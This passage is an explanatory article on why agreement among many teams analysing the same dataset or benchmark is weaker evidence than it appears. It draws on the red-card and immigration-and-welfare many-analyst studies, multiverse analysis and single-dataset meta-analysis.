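# Spurious agreement when many teams analyse the same dataset or benchmark

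## Why agreement on the same data is weaker than it looks

Agreement among results is spurious when shared data, measures, choices or selective reporting would produce it even if the claim were false. It can arise wherever many teams study one source of evidence, such as a public health survey, the records of a single experiment, or a standard set of questions for testing AI models. How much each new positive result adds depends on what the team changed and what it reused from earlier studies, so even twenty positive results from the same source may be weaker evidence than the proof they appear to be.

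If twenty teams each recruit their own patients to test whether a drug lowers blood pressure, bad luck in one trial does not affect the others, and twenty positive results are strong evidence that the drug works. If all twenty teams analyse the same patients, they share any bad luck in that sample. For example, the patients who received the drug may by chance have been healthier from the start, which could make all twenty results positive. Agreement then shows that the data contain a difference and that one analyst's slip or odd choice is unlikely to explain it, but it is much weaker evidence that the drug lowers blood pressure.

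### The basic terms

Researchers usually summarise a test by its p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one they observed if there were no real effect. By convention, they call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05. Even a perfectly conducted test of a non-existent effect will therefore produce a significant result, called a false positive, about one time in twenty.

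To compute a p-value, an analyst has to choose a sample, variables, a statistical model, controls and a method of inference. One complete set of these choices is a specification. Specification search means trying several specifications and reporting those that give a wanted or significant result, knowingly or not. The economist Edward Leamer devoted a book to the practice in 1978. In *Let's Take the Con out of Econometrics*, Leamer (1983) described economists who fitted "many, perhaps thousands" of models at the computer terminal and picked one or a few that pleased them. He granted that they often meant well, but held that the search invalidates the usual theory of inference. Spanos (2000), in *Revisiting data mining*, compares the searcher to a marksman who fires at a blank wall and then draws the bull's-eye around the hole. Readers seldom learned that a search had taken place. According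 to a standard econometrics textbook that Spanos quotes, this was because economists regarded the practice as reprehensible and had no practical way to work out correct p-values for the final equation.

Two newer kinds of study reveal the hidden specifications. In a many-analyst study, independent teams receive the same data and question, and each chooses its own analysis. In the best-known example, 29 teams analysed records of red cards in football. In a multiverse analysis, researchers run every combination of a set of defensible analysis choices and report all the results, sometimes as a specification curve, which plots them in order. Both designs show how much a result depends on the analyst, but neither adds observations to the data.

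AI developers and researchers also share data when they compare models on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. A test set consists of examples that they keep out of training and use only to score a model. Contamination, the presence of benchmark questions or answers in a model's training data, can raise a score without any gain in ability. When ten laboratories report that a technique improves results on one benchmark, they are in much the same position as ten analysts of one survey, because they all rely on the same questions, answer key and scoring rule.

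### Shared error and analyst error

Some simple algebra separates the errors that more teams can reduce from those they cannot. Write θ for the true effect. Team i's estimate, xᵢ, misses it by two amounts. The shared error, s, comes from the common data, measure or convention and is the same for every team. The analyst error, aᵢ, comes from the team's own choices and differs between teams:

xᵢ = θ + s + aᵢ

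Now take the average over N teams. The true effect and the shared error appear in every estimate, so they come through the averaging unchanged, while the analyst errors partly cancel. Suppose that the analyst errors are independent of one another and of s. The variance of the average is then

var(average) = var(s) + var(a)/N

When the teams' estimates are averaged, each additional team slightly reduces the variance due to errors that differ between teams, but adding teams does not reduce the variance due to errors they share. The square root of the total variance is the standard error, the usual measure of how far an estimate is likely to be from the truth.

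If 29 teams analyse the same dataset, and the shared error and the analyst error each have a standard deviation of 0.10, the variance of their average estimate is 0.01 + 0.01/29, or about 0.0103. This gives a standard error of about 0.102. Someone who treated the teams as 29 independent studies would divide the whole variance of a single estimate, 0.02, by 29 and get a standard error of about 0.026, about a quarter of the correct figure. The 29 teams together provide about as much information on the true effect as 1.9 independent studies, and adding more teams could not raise that number above two.

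The same numbers can produce a convincing false consensus. Suppose the true effect is zero and the shared error is +0.20. Each team calculates a standard error of 0.10 from the sampling noise in the data, so it calls an effect significant when its estimate is more than 0.196 (1.96 × 0.10) from zero. The estimates scatter around 0.20, again with a standard deviation of 0.10, so about half are above 0.196 and practically none are below −0.196. A reader would see about fifteen teams with a significant positive effect, none with a significant negative one, and nearly all the remaining teams leaning positive.

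If each team had drawn its own sample, with its own error instead of the shared one, two or three of the 29 would have crossed the threshold on the positive side and about as many on the negative side. Readers could have taken that conflict as a warning. With a standard deviation of 0.10, a shared error of at least 0.20 in either direction occurs in about one dataset in twenty.

Part of the shared error comes from chance in sampling, and a larger sample reduces it. The rest is bias, which can come from a survey question that respondents misread, a background factor that nobody recorded, or an answer key with mistakes in it. More data of the same kind do not reduce bias. Leamer illustrates this with an attempt to measure the width of a coin. He hands rulers to a room of volunteers, averages their measurements and gets 1.325 millimetres with a standard error of 0.013. Three more rooms of volunteers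 would halve the standard error, but he calls this a silly way to get a more accurate measurement. The rulers now limit the accuracy, so he needs a micrometer.

Leamer also showed that averaging two pieces of evidence halves the variance that comes from bias if their biases are independent. He called such evidence "qualitatively different" and found few examples of it in economics. He added that the data contain no information about the size of the bias, so an analyst has to judge it from outside the data. Anyone assessing a set of agreeing results therefore needs to establish what the teams shared, what they varied, and whether the result held when somebody replaced the shared part.

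### Selection

Agreement can also come from the choice of which results to publish. Suppose that researchers run S independent tests of effects that do not exist. Each test has a 95% chance of correctly finding nothing, and the chance that all of them do so is 0.95 multiplied by itself S times. The chance of at least one false positive is therefore

1 − (1 − 0.05)^S

If no real effects exist, the chance of getting at least one significant result at the 5% level is about 64% for twenty independent tests and more than 99% for a hundred. A researcher who runs twenty such tests and mentions only the significant ones will have something to report more often than not.

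Denton (1985), in *Data Mining as an Industry*, extended this reasoning from the individual to the profession. Suppose a hundred economists share a dataset, each runs one test, and journals publish only the results significant at the 5% level. If none of the effects exists, about five papers will appear. A single economist who ran the same hundred tests and reported only the best five would produce the same literature. So although each of the hundred acted honestly and none searched for a significant result, their published p-values deserve no more trust than the single economist's.

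Publishing only significant results produces agreement as well as error when theory or fashion favours one direction of effect. At the 5% level, two hundred tests of a non-existent effect give about five significant positive results and five significant negative ones. If researchers take the negative results for mistakes and leave them unpublished, the published record consists of five papers that all report a positive effect.

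Open data make Denton's case common. Thompson and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset decay and the problem of sequential analyses on open datasets*, treat all the tests that bear on one broad question in one dataset as a family, whoever ran them. In their example, a researcher runs two tests on a dataset and obtains p-values of 0.001 and 0.04. The usual correction for multiple tests leaves only the first significant. If two researchers each run one of the tests, both results count as significant. Thompson and colleagues see no good reason for the difference. If a change of analyst started a new family, anyone could avoid the correction by handing each test to a different person. They concede that statisticians have argued for decades over where a family ends, and that a study with a distinct question may reasonably be treated as the start of a new one.

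*Why multiple hypothesis test corrections provide poor control of false positives* (2021) reports that a single Alzheimer's disease neuroimaging collection has led to over 2,000 primary publications. According to the paper, when so many people analyse the same data in so many ways, someone will probably find and report each false positive in it, however careful each group is about its own tests.

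The formula for false positives assumes independent tests, but tests on shared data are usually not independent. In *Data Gluttony*, Dale, Rodu and colleagues (2025) simulated the effect of sharing a control group. They compared seven treatments that had no effect with untreated patients, using either one control group of 100 patients for all seven comparisons or a separate control group for each, and repeated this 10,000 times. The average rate of false positives was about 5% in both designs. Sharing the control group reduced the proportion of runs with at least one false positive from 31% to 23%, but raised the proportion with three or more from 0.4% to 2.9%, about a sevenfold increase. A reader can easily mistake such a cluster of errors for findings that support one another.

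Selection can occur even when an analyst runs only one test. If the analyst looks at the data before adopting sensible rules for excluding and coding cases, the data have still determined the test. Gelman and Loken explain in American Scientist's *The Statistical Crisis in Science* that this has the same effect as deliberate fishing. When teams share a dataset, a striking pattern in it can lead many of them to the same test.

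Using the same data twice is sometimes harmless, however. Spanos borrows a standard from the philosopher Deborah Mayo, under which a claim has passed a severe test only if it would very probably have failed had it been false. Checking a model's assumptions against the same data that suggested a problem with them can meet this standard. Searching through specifications until one gives a significant coefficient cannot, because with enough specifications the search will succeed whether or not the effect exists.

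### Imitation

Teams that have never met may still make the same choices because they have read the same papers. Leamer noticed this in economists' lists of control variables, which were "often based on whatever list the first researcher happened to select". He saw some merit in following a convention, since it keeps analysts from choosing controls to suit themselves. But it also spreads one person's arbitrary decision through a whole literature.

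In the formula, imitation moves part of the analyst error into the shared error, which makes the results look more consistent but their average less reliable. If half of the variance in analyst error among the 29 teams came from habits they had all picked up from the same early paper, the standard error of their average would rise from 0.102 to 0.123, while the standard deviation of the estimates around that average would fall from 0.10 to 0.07.

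Researchers copy questions as well as methods. Dale and colleagues describe a common cycle in which one researcher publishes a result from a large registry, and another reads it, forms a related hypothesis and tests it on the same registry. They simulated one such case with two groups of 100 patients with identical survival prospects. The first test compared survival up to one year, and the second up to five years. When the first test wrongly found a difference, the second also found one in 85% of cases, compared with about 5% if it had used new patients. A reader would naturally take the five-year result as confirmation of the first. As a simple precaution, Dale and colleagues suggest dividing the patients at random and running the one-year test on one half and the five-year test on the other.

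Greene's *Data Mining* (2018) contrasts economics with experimental science. An experimenter and an economist may both explore a first sample and adjust their models to it. The experimenter can then generate a second sample and run the real test on it, while the economist has to wait for more history. According to Greene, an economist who is guided by other people's regressions on overlapping data takes part in collective data mining, even if they run only one regression themselves.

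### Pooling results from one dataset

Meta-analysis is the standard method for combining estimates from several studies into one, with more weight on the more precise studies. It assumes that the studies' sampling errors are independent, which is reasonable when each study has its own participants. The standard error of the pooled estimate then shrinks towards zero as studies accumulate. Some many-analyst projects have applied the same method to their teams' results. *Single-Dataset Meta-Analysis for Many-Analysts and Multiverse Studies* (Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues, 2025) uses an extreme case to show why this fails. If an unlimited number of teams ran the identical analysis on one dataset, ordinary meta-analysis would leave no uncertainty about the effect, even though the teams after the first had added no new information.

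The fault lies in how the method counts evidence. It multiplies together one likelihood per team, a likelihood being the probability of that team's result under each possible value of the true effect. With K teams, the same data enter the calculation K times. Bartoš and colleagues raise each team's likelihood to the power 1/K, so that the data count once in total. In practice this takes two steps. An ordinary model first estimates τ, the standard deviation of the differences that analysts' choices cause. A second model then keeps τ fixed and pools the estimates after multiplying every sampling variance by K. If all the teams report the same standard error, se, the pooled estimate has

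standard error = √(se² + τ²/K)

This is the earlier formula again, with se² as the variance of the shared error and τ² as the variance of the analyst error.

Correcting for the shared data can reverse a conclusion. Bartoš and colleagues reanalysed a study in which sixteen teams had used a large European survey of people over fifty to ask whether unmarried people have a higher risk of cardiovascular disease. With the teams' various sets of control variables, the relative risk was always between 1.10 and 1.16. In an ordinary Bayesian meta-analysis of those estimates, the data are about 120,000 times more probable if there is an effect than if there is none. The version that accounts for the shared dataset gives a relative risk of 1.12, with a 95% interval from 0.98 to 1.28, and the data are about seven times more probable if there is no effect. That last ratio is partly due to the very wide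 range of effects they allowed for in advance. Their non-Bayesian version gives a p-value of 0.097, which is weak evidence of an effect.

Multiverse analyses are even more exposed to this problem, because a computer can generate thousands of specifications. Bartoš and colleagues took 1,667 specifications from a study of screen use and well-being among British adolescents. Ordinary meta-analysis, which counts the data again for each specification, put the association between −0.011 and −0.009 and so appeared to show a tiny but certain harm. When the data were counted only once, the interval ran from −0.03 to 0.01, which includes zero.

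The method requires that the teams estimate the same quantity and that their analyses be a fair sample of the reasonable ones. The second condition is harder to defend for a multiverse that includes implausible combinations. The first step may also underestimate τ, because an ordinary model assumes that both sampling error and analysts' choices make estimates differ, but sampling error does not cause differences between teams that share a sample. This matters little with many teams, because the formula divides τ² by K. A more serious limit is that se measures only sampling error. If the survey question was a bad one, the corrected interval is still centred on the wrong value.

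### Disagreement does not rule out a shared error

Teams that reach different answers can still show spurious agreement. In the formula, differences between teams reflect only the analyst error, and the shared error can be large or small whatever those differences are. In the example with a true effect of zero, the 29 estimates would run from roughly 0 to 0.40, and about half would be significant. Commentators would debate why the teams differed so much, and many would settle on the average of 0.20 as the moderate reading. In the marriage study, the estimates barely differed, and the data were still compatible with no effect.

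Leamer used murder rates in 44 US states in 1950 to ask whether executions deter murder. A regression with all the candidate variables implied that each execution prevented thirteen murders, with a standard error of seven. He then calculated the range of estimates that researchers with different convictions could get by dropping the variables they considered doubtful. A researcher who regarded both punishments and economic incentives as essential would always find that each execution prevented between 10 and 16 murders. One who insisted only on the economic variables could find anything from 26 murders prevented to 12 caused. Even if every researcher had estimated thirteen, they would all have relied on one year's differences between the same 44 states, and on the assumption that states with more executions did not differ from the others in some unrecorded way.

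## Twenty-nine teams and the red-card data

In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) asked 29 teams whether referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. A red card sends a player off for the rest of the match and leaves his team one player short. Referees give red cards for offences such as violent tackles and often have to judge the player's intent, so prejudice could plausibly affect the decision.

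### The data and the stages of the project

A sports statistics company supplied records of 2,053 men who played in the top divisions of England, France, Germany and Spain in the 2012–13 season. The records went back to the start of each man's career and included all 3,147 referees the players had encountered. Each of the 146,028 rows paired one player with one referee and gave the number of matches they shared and the cards the player received. Two raters who did not know the research question judged skin tone from photographs on a five-point scale, which the organisers rescaled to run from 0 (very light) to 1 (very dark).

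The 61 analysts came from psychology, statistics, economics, sociology and other fields, and 38 of them held doctorates. Each team first analysed the data on its own. The organisers then circulated the methods without the results, and each team received comments from about five others. Teams could revise their analyses before submitting final reports, and they compared and debated results only after that. In a last round, analysts who knew a particular technique assessed the reports that used it.

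The debate revealed that ten teams had controlled for a player's club or league. This mattered because the data recorded a player's club and league only at the time the company compiled it, while the red cards dated from his whole career. The organisers asked the ten teams to rerun their models without these controls and let each team decide which version to keep. One analyst, D. Molden, objected that 150 to 200 players per league moved each year, so he considered the controls a major mistake, not a defensible choice.

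### What the teams found

The organisers expressed every result as an odds ratio. If an event has probability p, its odds are p/(1 − p), and the odds ratio here is

odds of a red card for a very dark-skinned player / odds of a red card for a very light-skinned player

An odds ratio of 1 means no difference. Players in these data received a red card in about 0.43% of their matches. If very light-skinned players had a 0.40% chance per match, an odds ratio of 1.31 would give very dark-skinned players a chance of about 0.52%, or roughly one extra red card per 800 matches.

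Twenty teams found a significant positive effect, nine found no significant effect, and none found a significant negative one. The odds ratios ran from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31, and 19 of the 29 lay between 1.2 and 1.5. Every team took account of the number of matches, but beyond that they used 21 different sets of control variables. Six of the results show how the verdicts came about:

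| Model | Odds ratio | 95% interval | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-inflated Poisson regression | 0.89 | 0.49 to 1.60 | No |
| Multilevel regression | 1.03 | 1.01 to 1.05 | Yes |
| Linear probability model | 1.28 | 0.77 to 2.13 | No |
| Logistic regression, clustered errors | 1.28 | 1.04 to 1.57 | Yes |
| Mixed-model logistic regression | 1.31 | 1.10 to 1.56 | Yes |
| Poisson regression | 2.93 | 0.11 to 78.66 | No |

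Two teams estimated the same odds ratio, 1.28, but only one found it significant, because the other's interval was much wider. Another team's estimate of 1.03 was also counted as significant. The organisers had converted that estimate and the second-highest, 2.88, from regression coefficients on a different scale, so some of the spread may come from the conversion. The highest estimate, 2.93, has an interval so wide that it is compatible with almost any answer.

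Differences between the analysts explained little of the spread in their estimates. Among the nine teams with the strongest statistical credentials, 78% found a significant effect, compared with 68% of the rest, and the estimates varied about as much in both groups. The correlation between a team leader's belief before seeing the data and the team's final estimate was only 0.14. By the time of the final reports it had risen to 0.43, which suggests that the leaders adjusted their beliefs to their results. The median odds ratio was similar for methods that other analysts trusted in peer ratings (1.31) and for the rest (1.28). With 29 teams, these comparisons could easily miss a moderate influence (the interval for the correlation with prior belief runs from −0.25 to 0.49), but they don't support the idea that good analysts agreed and weak ones produced the spread.

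### What a majority of 20 to 9 is worth

If each team had collected its own records and referees treated all players alike, 20 significant positive results out of 29 would be practically impossible. But the teams shared their records, so the majority means something more modest. As Silberzahn and colleagues put it, if they had picked one of these teams at random to do the study alone, there would have been a 69% chance of a significant positive result.

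The mixed-model logistic regression in the table shows roughly how much evidence the data contain. Its interval, 1.10 to 1.56, corresponds to a p-value of about 0.002. If all 29 teams had reported exactly this result, the interval would be no narrower, by the variance formula in the previous section. But a reader who pooled the 29 results as separate studies would get 1.27 to 1.35.

On that model, luck in the sample is unlikely to explain the positive results, though the sample is smaller than 146,028 rows might suggest. One rater placed 98 players in the darkest category and the other placed 126. At the average of 0.89 red cards per player, that group would have received only about 90 to 110 red cards over their careers. A few unusually rough players among them could have raised many teams' estimates together. One team found that five outliers strongly influenced its result, although others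 that checked their own models found no such dependence.

Bias is a greater worry, because all the teams worked with the same measures and the same missing data. The two skin-tone ratings correlated at 0.92, but both raters used the same photographs and could have made the same mistakes about what a referee saw on the pitch. Nearly a quarter of the players had no photograph, and these were mostly newcomers or players just signed from a lower league. The data did not include minutes played, the number or severity of a player's fouls, or his position at the time of each card. If darker-skinned players played more minutes per match, or if coaches more often gave them roles that involve hard tackling, most reasonable analyses would show more red cards for them even if every referee were fair.

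Estimates that stay similar across many sets of controls can still be biased. Rohrer, Davey Smith and Munafò (2025), in *What can be learned when multiple analysts arrive at different estimates*, discuss the study of marriage and heart disease, in which the choice of controls also made little difference. They offer an optimistic explanation, that background factors barely distorted the comparison, and a pessimistic one, that they distorted it so much that even the longest list of controls could not remove the bias. The teams' agreement is equally compatible with both.

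At the end of the project, 78% of the football analysts agreed that the relationship was positive and its cause unknown. On a scale from 1 to 7, the analysts rated the statement that referee bias was the likely cause at 3.37 on average, below the midpoint of 4. The 20-to-9 majority is therefore good evidence of an association in these records but much weaker evidence of prejudice among referees.

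### Was the question clear?

In 2021 two sociologists at LMU Munich reanalysed the data and argued that much of the disagreement arose because the teams interpreted the research question differently. They found at least four interpretations in the teams' reports. Some teams compared the red-card rates of dark- and light-skinned players, which requires no controls. Most tried to measure discrimination, meaning the difference that remains between players who are alike in position, build and other relevant respects. Others looked for the model that best predicted red cards and checked whether skin tone improved the prediction. Still others tried unorthodox methods to widen the project's range of answers.

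The right controls depend on which of these questions an analyst wants to answer. Six teams controlled for goals scored, which may help to predict red cards but can bias an estimate of discrimination. A player who is sent off and then suspended has less time to score, so the number of goals is partly a result of the red card.

The sociologists could not classify every team with confidence, so they chose the question about discrimination and ran a multiverse analysis of it. They allowed three treatments each of age, height, weight, position and club or country, and two of the proportion of matches won, giving 3⁵ × 2 = 486 specifications. All 486 odds ratios were above 1, with a median of 1.28, and 68% were significant. The odds ratios had a standard deviation of 0.06, compared with 0.45 among the 29 teams.

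Much of that contrast comes from two estimates, the odds ratios of 2.88 and 2.93. Without them, the standard deviation among the other 27 teams is about 0.18, still three times the figure in the reanalysis. Part of the remaining gap comes from the reanalysis's design. As the sociologists acknowledge, a computer that varies a fixed set of controls in one type of model cannot reproduce coding errors, unusual models or the other surprises of real research.

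They also warned that their results could agree and still be wrong. Starting from a model with an odds ratio of 1.29 and a p-value of 0.019, they calculated how strong an unrecorded factor would have to be to make the result insignificant. A factor with a correlation of 0.1 with skin tone and about 0.05 with red cards would be enough. Since some recorded variables, such as weight, came close to that strength, they thought it very likely that better data would show no racial bias in red cards. The calculation does not show that this is very likely, because a small change is enough to make a result with a p-value of 0.019 insignificant, and an unrecorded factor could just as easily be hiding a larger effect.

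They came closest to replacing a shared part of the study when they changed the outcome from red cards to yellow cards, the milder penalty. Darker-skinned players were significantly less likely to receive yellow cards, and this result was about as stable across specifications as the red-card result. Referees who upgraded yellow-card fouls to red for darker-skinned players would produce both patterns. But players averaged 27 yellow cards and fewer than one red, so upgrading could lower the yellow-card count only slightly. The yellow-card result makes a general prejudice among referees harder to believe, although it comes from the same players and photographs and has the same missing variables.

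Rohrer and colleagues accept that the question was vague but add that many-analyst studies only expose a problem common in ordinary research. Huntington-Klein and Portner tested the criticism in *The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics* (2025). They had 146 teams estimate how a US programme for immigrants who had arrived as children affected their chances of working full-time. Each team did the task three times, first with a free choice of method, then with a prescribed comparison between two groups, and finally with the same comparison on data the organisers had already cleaned.

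With the prescribed comparison, the range of the middle half of the estimates widened from 3.1 to 4.0 percentage points, which suggests that vagueness was not the main problem. The organisers attribute the widening largely to teams that did not follow the instructions fully. With the cleaned data, the range narrowed to 2.4 points, although the fall in variance was not statistically significant. So a clear question helps only if analysts also turn the raw data into the same groups and variables.

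The median estimate in that experiment also rose, from 2.6 points when the teams had a free choice to 5.1 points when they used the cleaned data. The teams agreed more closely on the larger effect, but their agreement does not show which figure is nearer the truth. By the last round, a mistake in the organisers' cleaning or choice of comparison group would have affected every team.

### A hundred published studies

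The red-card project and the 73-team study of immigration and welfare each concern a single question, and organisers may pick questions on which analysts are likely to differ. Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland (2026), with a large group of collaborators, sampled more broadly in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*. They took one claim from each of 100 studies published between 2009 and 2018 in journals in economics, psychology, political science and related fields. At least five analysts received the original data for each claim, analysed them as they thought best and reported one main result, giving 504 reanalyses in total.

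They compared effects using Cohen's d, which expresses the difference between two groups in standard deviations. Only 34% of the new estimates came within 0.05 of the original, and 57% came within 0.20. Conclusions agreed more often than estimates. In 74% of the reanalyses the analyst reached the same conclusion as the original study, in 24% the analyst found no effect or an inconclusive result, and in 2% the analyst found an effect in the opposite direction. All the reanalysts supported the original conclusion for 34 of the 100 claims, and more than half did for 80.

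Some features of the project probably raised the rate of agreement. The organisers excluded studies if they could not obtain the data or had failed to reproduce the published results with the original method. The reanalysts also had the original article, which may have led them to use similar methods, though some may have wanted to find something new.

The 74% measures how often conclusions survive a change of analyst. It does not show what share of the claims are true, because the reanalysts used the original data, not a new sample. If a treatment has no effect, about one in thirty experiments with 50 people in each of two groups will still show a difference of at least d = 0.43, the median of the original effects. Careful reanalysts of such an experiment will find that difference too. A failed reanalysis does not prove a claim false either, since the new analyst may have chosen a less sensitive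 method.

The effects tended to shrink on reanalysis, with the mean falling from 0.73 to 0.49 and the median from 0.43 to 0.35. Aczel and colleagues say that the original authors may have leaned towards large effects, the reanalysts towards small ones, or both. Selection alone can produce some shrinkage, even if everyone was impartial. Each claim in the sample rested on a statistically significant result, and analyses that give a large estimate by chance are more likely to reach significance, whereas a reanalysis doesn't have to. But the reanalysts used data from the same participants, so any part of an effect that was due to luck in recruiting them would remain.

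The clearest difference was between experiments and observational studies, in which researchers record what happens without assigning treatments. Aczel and colleagues found that 44% of the new estimates for experiments fell within 0.05 of the original, compared with 28% for observational studies. All the reanalysts backed the original conclusion in nearly half of the experiments and in less than a third of the observational studies. Experiments usually leave fewer decisions to the analyst, which would explain the closer agreement. Their claims may also deserve more trust because random assignment protects against hidden differences between groups, which are a problem in the football data.

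Neither larger samples nor greater self-rated expertise brought closer agreement. The main disciplines differed little. Analyses that peer reviewers rated high-quality matched the original conclusions somewhat less often than those rated medium. This may be noise, or sophisticated methods may give analysts more ways to differ.

Aczel and colleagues recommend combining reanalysis with new samples, because each provides information that the other cannot. If a claim holds under one method but fails under another, and the same split appears in several new samples, then the claim depends on the method, and researchers need to work out which method measures what the theory is about. If the method that supports the claim changes from one sample to the next, the original split was probably due to chance.

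## Seventy-three teams on immigration and welfare, and the dispute over their results

Nearly all the red-card teams' estimates fell on the same side of no effect, but a larger project on immigration produced estimates on both sides. In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) gave 73 teams the same survey data and asked them to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies such as pensions and unemployment benefits. Just over three years later, a second study used the teams' results to examine whether researchers' politics shape their findings. This led to a dispute in which both sides counted specifications and reached totals that supported opposite conclusions.

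### One survey and a common first task

The hypothesis has a long history. The economists Alberto Alesina and Edward Glaeser, for example, traced differences between North American and European welfare systems to the ethnic diversity that immigration brings. The organisers gave the 161 researchers data to test it from the International Social Survey Program, an opinion survey used in more than 10,000 published studies. Respondents said whether the government should be responsible for six things: jobs for everyone who wants one, health care, housing, decent living standards for the old and for the unemployed, and smaller income differences. The organisers added two yearly measures of immigration for each country, the share of immigrants in the population (the stock) and the net change in that share (the flow).

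The data covered 31 countries and up to five survey waves between 1985 and 2016. The immigration figures describe countries, not individuals, so each measure has at most 155 different values, however many thousands of people answered the survey. Because all the teams used the same data, anything peculiar about those countries in those years could affect all their results.

Every team also had to start by reproducing the numbers in a 2014 study by David Brady and Ryan Finnigan, who had used part of the same survey and found little support for the hypothesis. The teams then designed what they considered the best test and submitted a plan before running it. The organisers promised everyone coauthorship whatever the result, so nobody needed a striking finding.

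One team decided that the survey could not test the hypothesis reliably and stopped there. Another team's models produced no usable numbers. The remaining 71 teams reported 1,253 estimates, with between 1 and 124 models per team.

### How far apart were the results?

If each team counts equally, about 25% of the estimates were significant and negative, as the hypothesis predicts, 17% were significant and positive, and 58% were not significant. The teams' written conclusions contained 89 verdicts, because 16 teams judged the stock and the flow of immigration separately. Teams supported the hypothesis in 23 verdicts, rejected it in 54 and declared it untestable with these data in 12. "Rejected" generally included inconclusive results.

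To find out why the teams' estimates differed, Breznau and colleagues recorded 166 features of the models and teams, including the choice of countries, the type of regression and the analysts' experience. They used the 107 features shared by at least three teams to predict the estimates. Design decisions explained 2.6% of the total variance, and researchers' expertise, beliefs and attitudes explained at most 1.2%. Overall, 95.2% of the total variance remained unexplained, as did 82.4% of the variance between teams. They concluded that the rest came from small decisions that analysts hardly notice making.

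Their own comparison casts doubt on that conclusion. They also used a computer to run 2,304 models built from a fixed list of choices. Those choices fully determined the results, yet a similar calculation attributed only about 16% of the variance to them. One likely reason is that a choice can raise the estimate when combined with some choices and lower it when combined with others, so its average effect is small even when its effect in individual models is large. Breznau and colleagues did look for such combinations, but 71 teams are too few to test many of them at once. The 95.2% therefore includes effects of recorded decisions that the method could not detect.

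Much of the variation also lay within teams. *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight* (Engzell, 2023) points out that six survey questions and two measures of immigration amount to several hypotheses, so it would be remarkable if the results did not vary. The 2014 study alone contained 174 estimates, some negative, some positive and some indistinguishable from zero. *Heterogeneity in effect size estimates* (2024) leaves the project out of its comparison of many-analyst studies because it is unclear which estimate to take as each team's answer. Aczel and colleagues avoided this problem by asking each analyst for one main result.

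In *Reply to Engzell*, Breznau and Rinke (2023) answered that they had wanted to recreate a common situation in social science, in which researchers have a hypothesis and some data that seem suitable for testing it. They had not set out to find the best test of the hypothesis or to replicate earlier work. The design does recreate that situation, but the spread of results mixes disagreements about method with differences in the questions the teams tested.

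A more damaging objection was that the effects were consistently small. Mathur, Covington and VanderWeele (2023), in *Variation across analysts in statistical significance, yet consistently small effect sizes*, calculated that 90% of the standardised estimates lay between −0.037 and 0.037. If both variables are in standard deviations, even an estimate at the edge of that range links a difference of one standard deviation in immigration to a difference of less than 4% of a standard deviation in support for welfare. The teams seemed to disagree widely because readers were comparing which estimates were statistically significant.

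In a large survey, even a tiny estimate can cross that threshold, especially if the model treats people in the same country as independent sources of information about immigration. The teams often, but not always, accounted for this grouping by country.

Breznau, Rinke and Wuttke (2023), in *Reply to Mathur et al.*, accepted the point and wrote that they should have paid more attention to effect sizes. They added that the teams had made the same mistake. The more significant negative estimates a team found, the more likely it was to declare the hypothesis supported (a correlation of 0.55), even though the effects were consistently small.

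### Agreement near zero

In terms of effect size, most of the teams agreed that the effect was close to zero. Engzell suggested that the project might well count as a successful replication of the 2014 result. But the teams used the same survey questions and the same kind of comparison between countries as that study. They also used many of the same respondents, because the 2016 wave and the additional countries replaced only part of the sample. If, for example, people in different countries understand "the government's responsibility" differently, the old and new results could share the same error.

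The first task may also have made the teams' estimates more alike. Before designing their own tests, all the teams had rebuilt the same set of models and found a null result. Most then submitted at least 12 models, one for each pairing of a survey question with a measure of immigration. Borjas and Breznau (2026) write in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, the project's second study, that it would not be surprising if the first task had influenced the distribution of estimates, which cluster around zero whatever the team's politics.

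The organisers had good reason to set the task, because it familiarised the teams with the data and with a typical study in the field. But every team did it, so the experiment provides no way to measure how strongly it influenced their analyses. If it led teams to keep features of the 2014 models that they would otherwise have changed, some analyst errors that would have differed between teams were instead shared.

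### Did the teams' politics affect their estimates?

Before the teams analysed the data, the organisers asked each researcher whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. The 2022 paper reported no significant relationship between the answers and the results. George Borjas, an economist at Harvard, and Nate Breznau, one of the original organisers, reanalysed the same 1,253 estimates from 71 teams and reached the opposite conclusion.

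Borjas and Breznau (2026, supplementary materials) classified a team as pro-immigration if more than half of its members gave one of the two most favourable answers. They classified a team as anti-immigration if it had no such majority and at least one member held a strongly restrictive view. They classified all other teams as moderate. An estimate is positive if more immigration goes with more support for social programmes.

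| Type of team | Teams | Raw average estimate | Adjusted difference from moderate teams | Average peer rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-immigration | 31 | 0.014 | +0.027 | −0.33 |
| Moderate | 31 | −0.008 | – | 0.35 |
| Anti-immigration | 9 | −0.019 | −0.057 | 0.03 |

The raw averages follow the expected order, but the gap between the pro- and anti-immigration teams is 0.033, which Borjas and Breznau call small. After they adjusted for team size, statistical skill, experience of the topic and academic discipline, the gap grew to 0.085 (standard error 0.031, p = 0.008). The 95% interval is about 0.02 to 0.15, so the effect could be slight or very large.

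Almost all of this increase comes from the controls for discipline. Borjas and Breznau argue that a researcher's field may influence both their politics and their methods, so a fair comparison must be between people with similar training. Such a comparison could reveal a gap that the overall averages hide. In a hypothetical example, pro-immigration teams average 0.00 and anti-immigration teams −0.08 in discipline A, while the averages in discipline B are 0.08 and 0.00. The gap is 0.08 in both. If three-quarters of the pro-immigration teams work in A and three-quarters of the anti-immigration teams work in B, the overall averages are 0.02 and −0.02, a gap of only 0.04.

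Borjas and Breznau deliberately left out variables that describe the models, such as the type of regression or the choice of countries. In their view, ideology affects the estimates by leading researchers to choose different specifications, so controlling for those choices would remove the effect they wanted to measure. They attribute the 2022 null finding to a regression that included such variables.

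The principle is sound, but it does not fully explain the change. The 2022 paper also compared researchers' attitudes with each team's average estimate, without any specification variables, and found no significant correlation. The new result depends on the adjustment for discipline.

To show how ideology might affect the estimates, Borjas and Breznau singled out five decisions: whether to merge the survey questions into one scale, whether to use the stock or the flow of immigration, whether to use a multilevel model, whether to include all the countries, and whether to include the 2016 wave. The teams used 58 combinations of these. Borjas and Breznau averaged the estimates from each combination and found that pro-immigration teams chose combinations with averages 0.058 higher than those chosen by anti-immigration teams. They concluded that the five decisions account for 68% of the gap.

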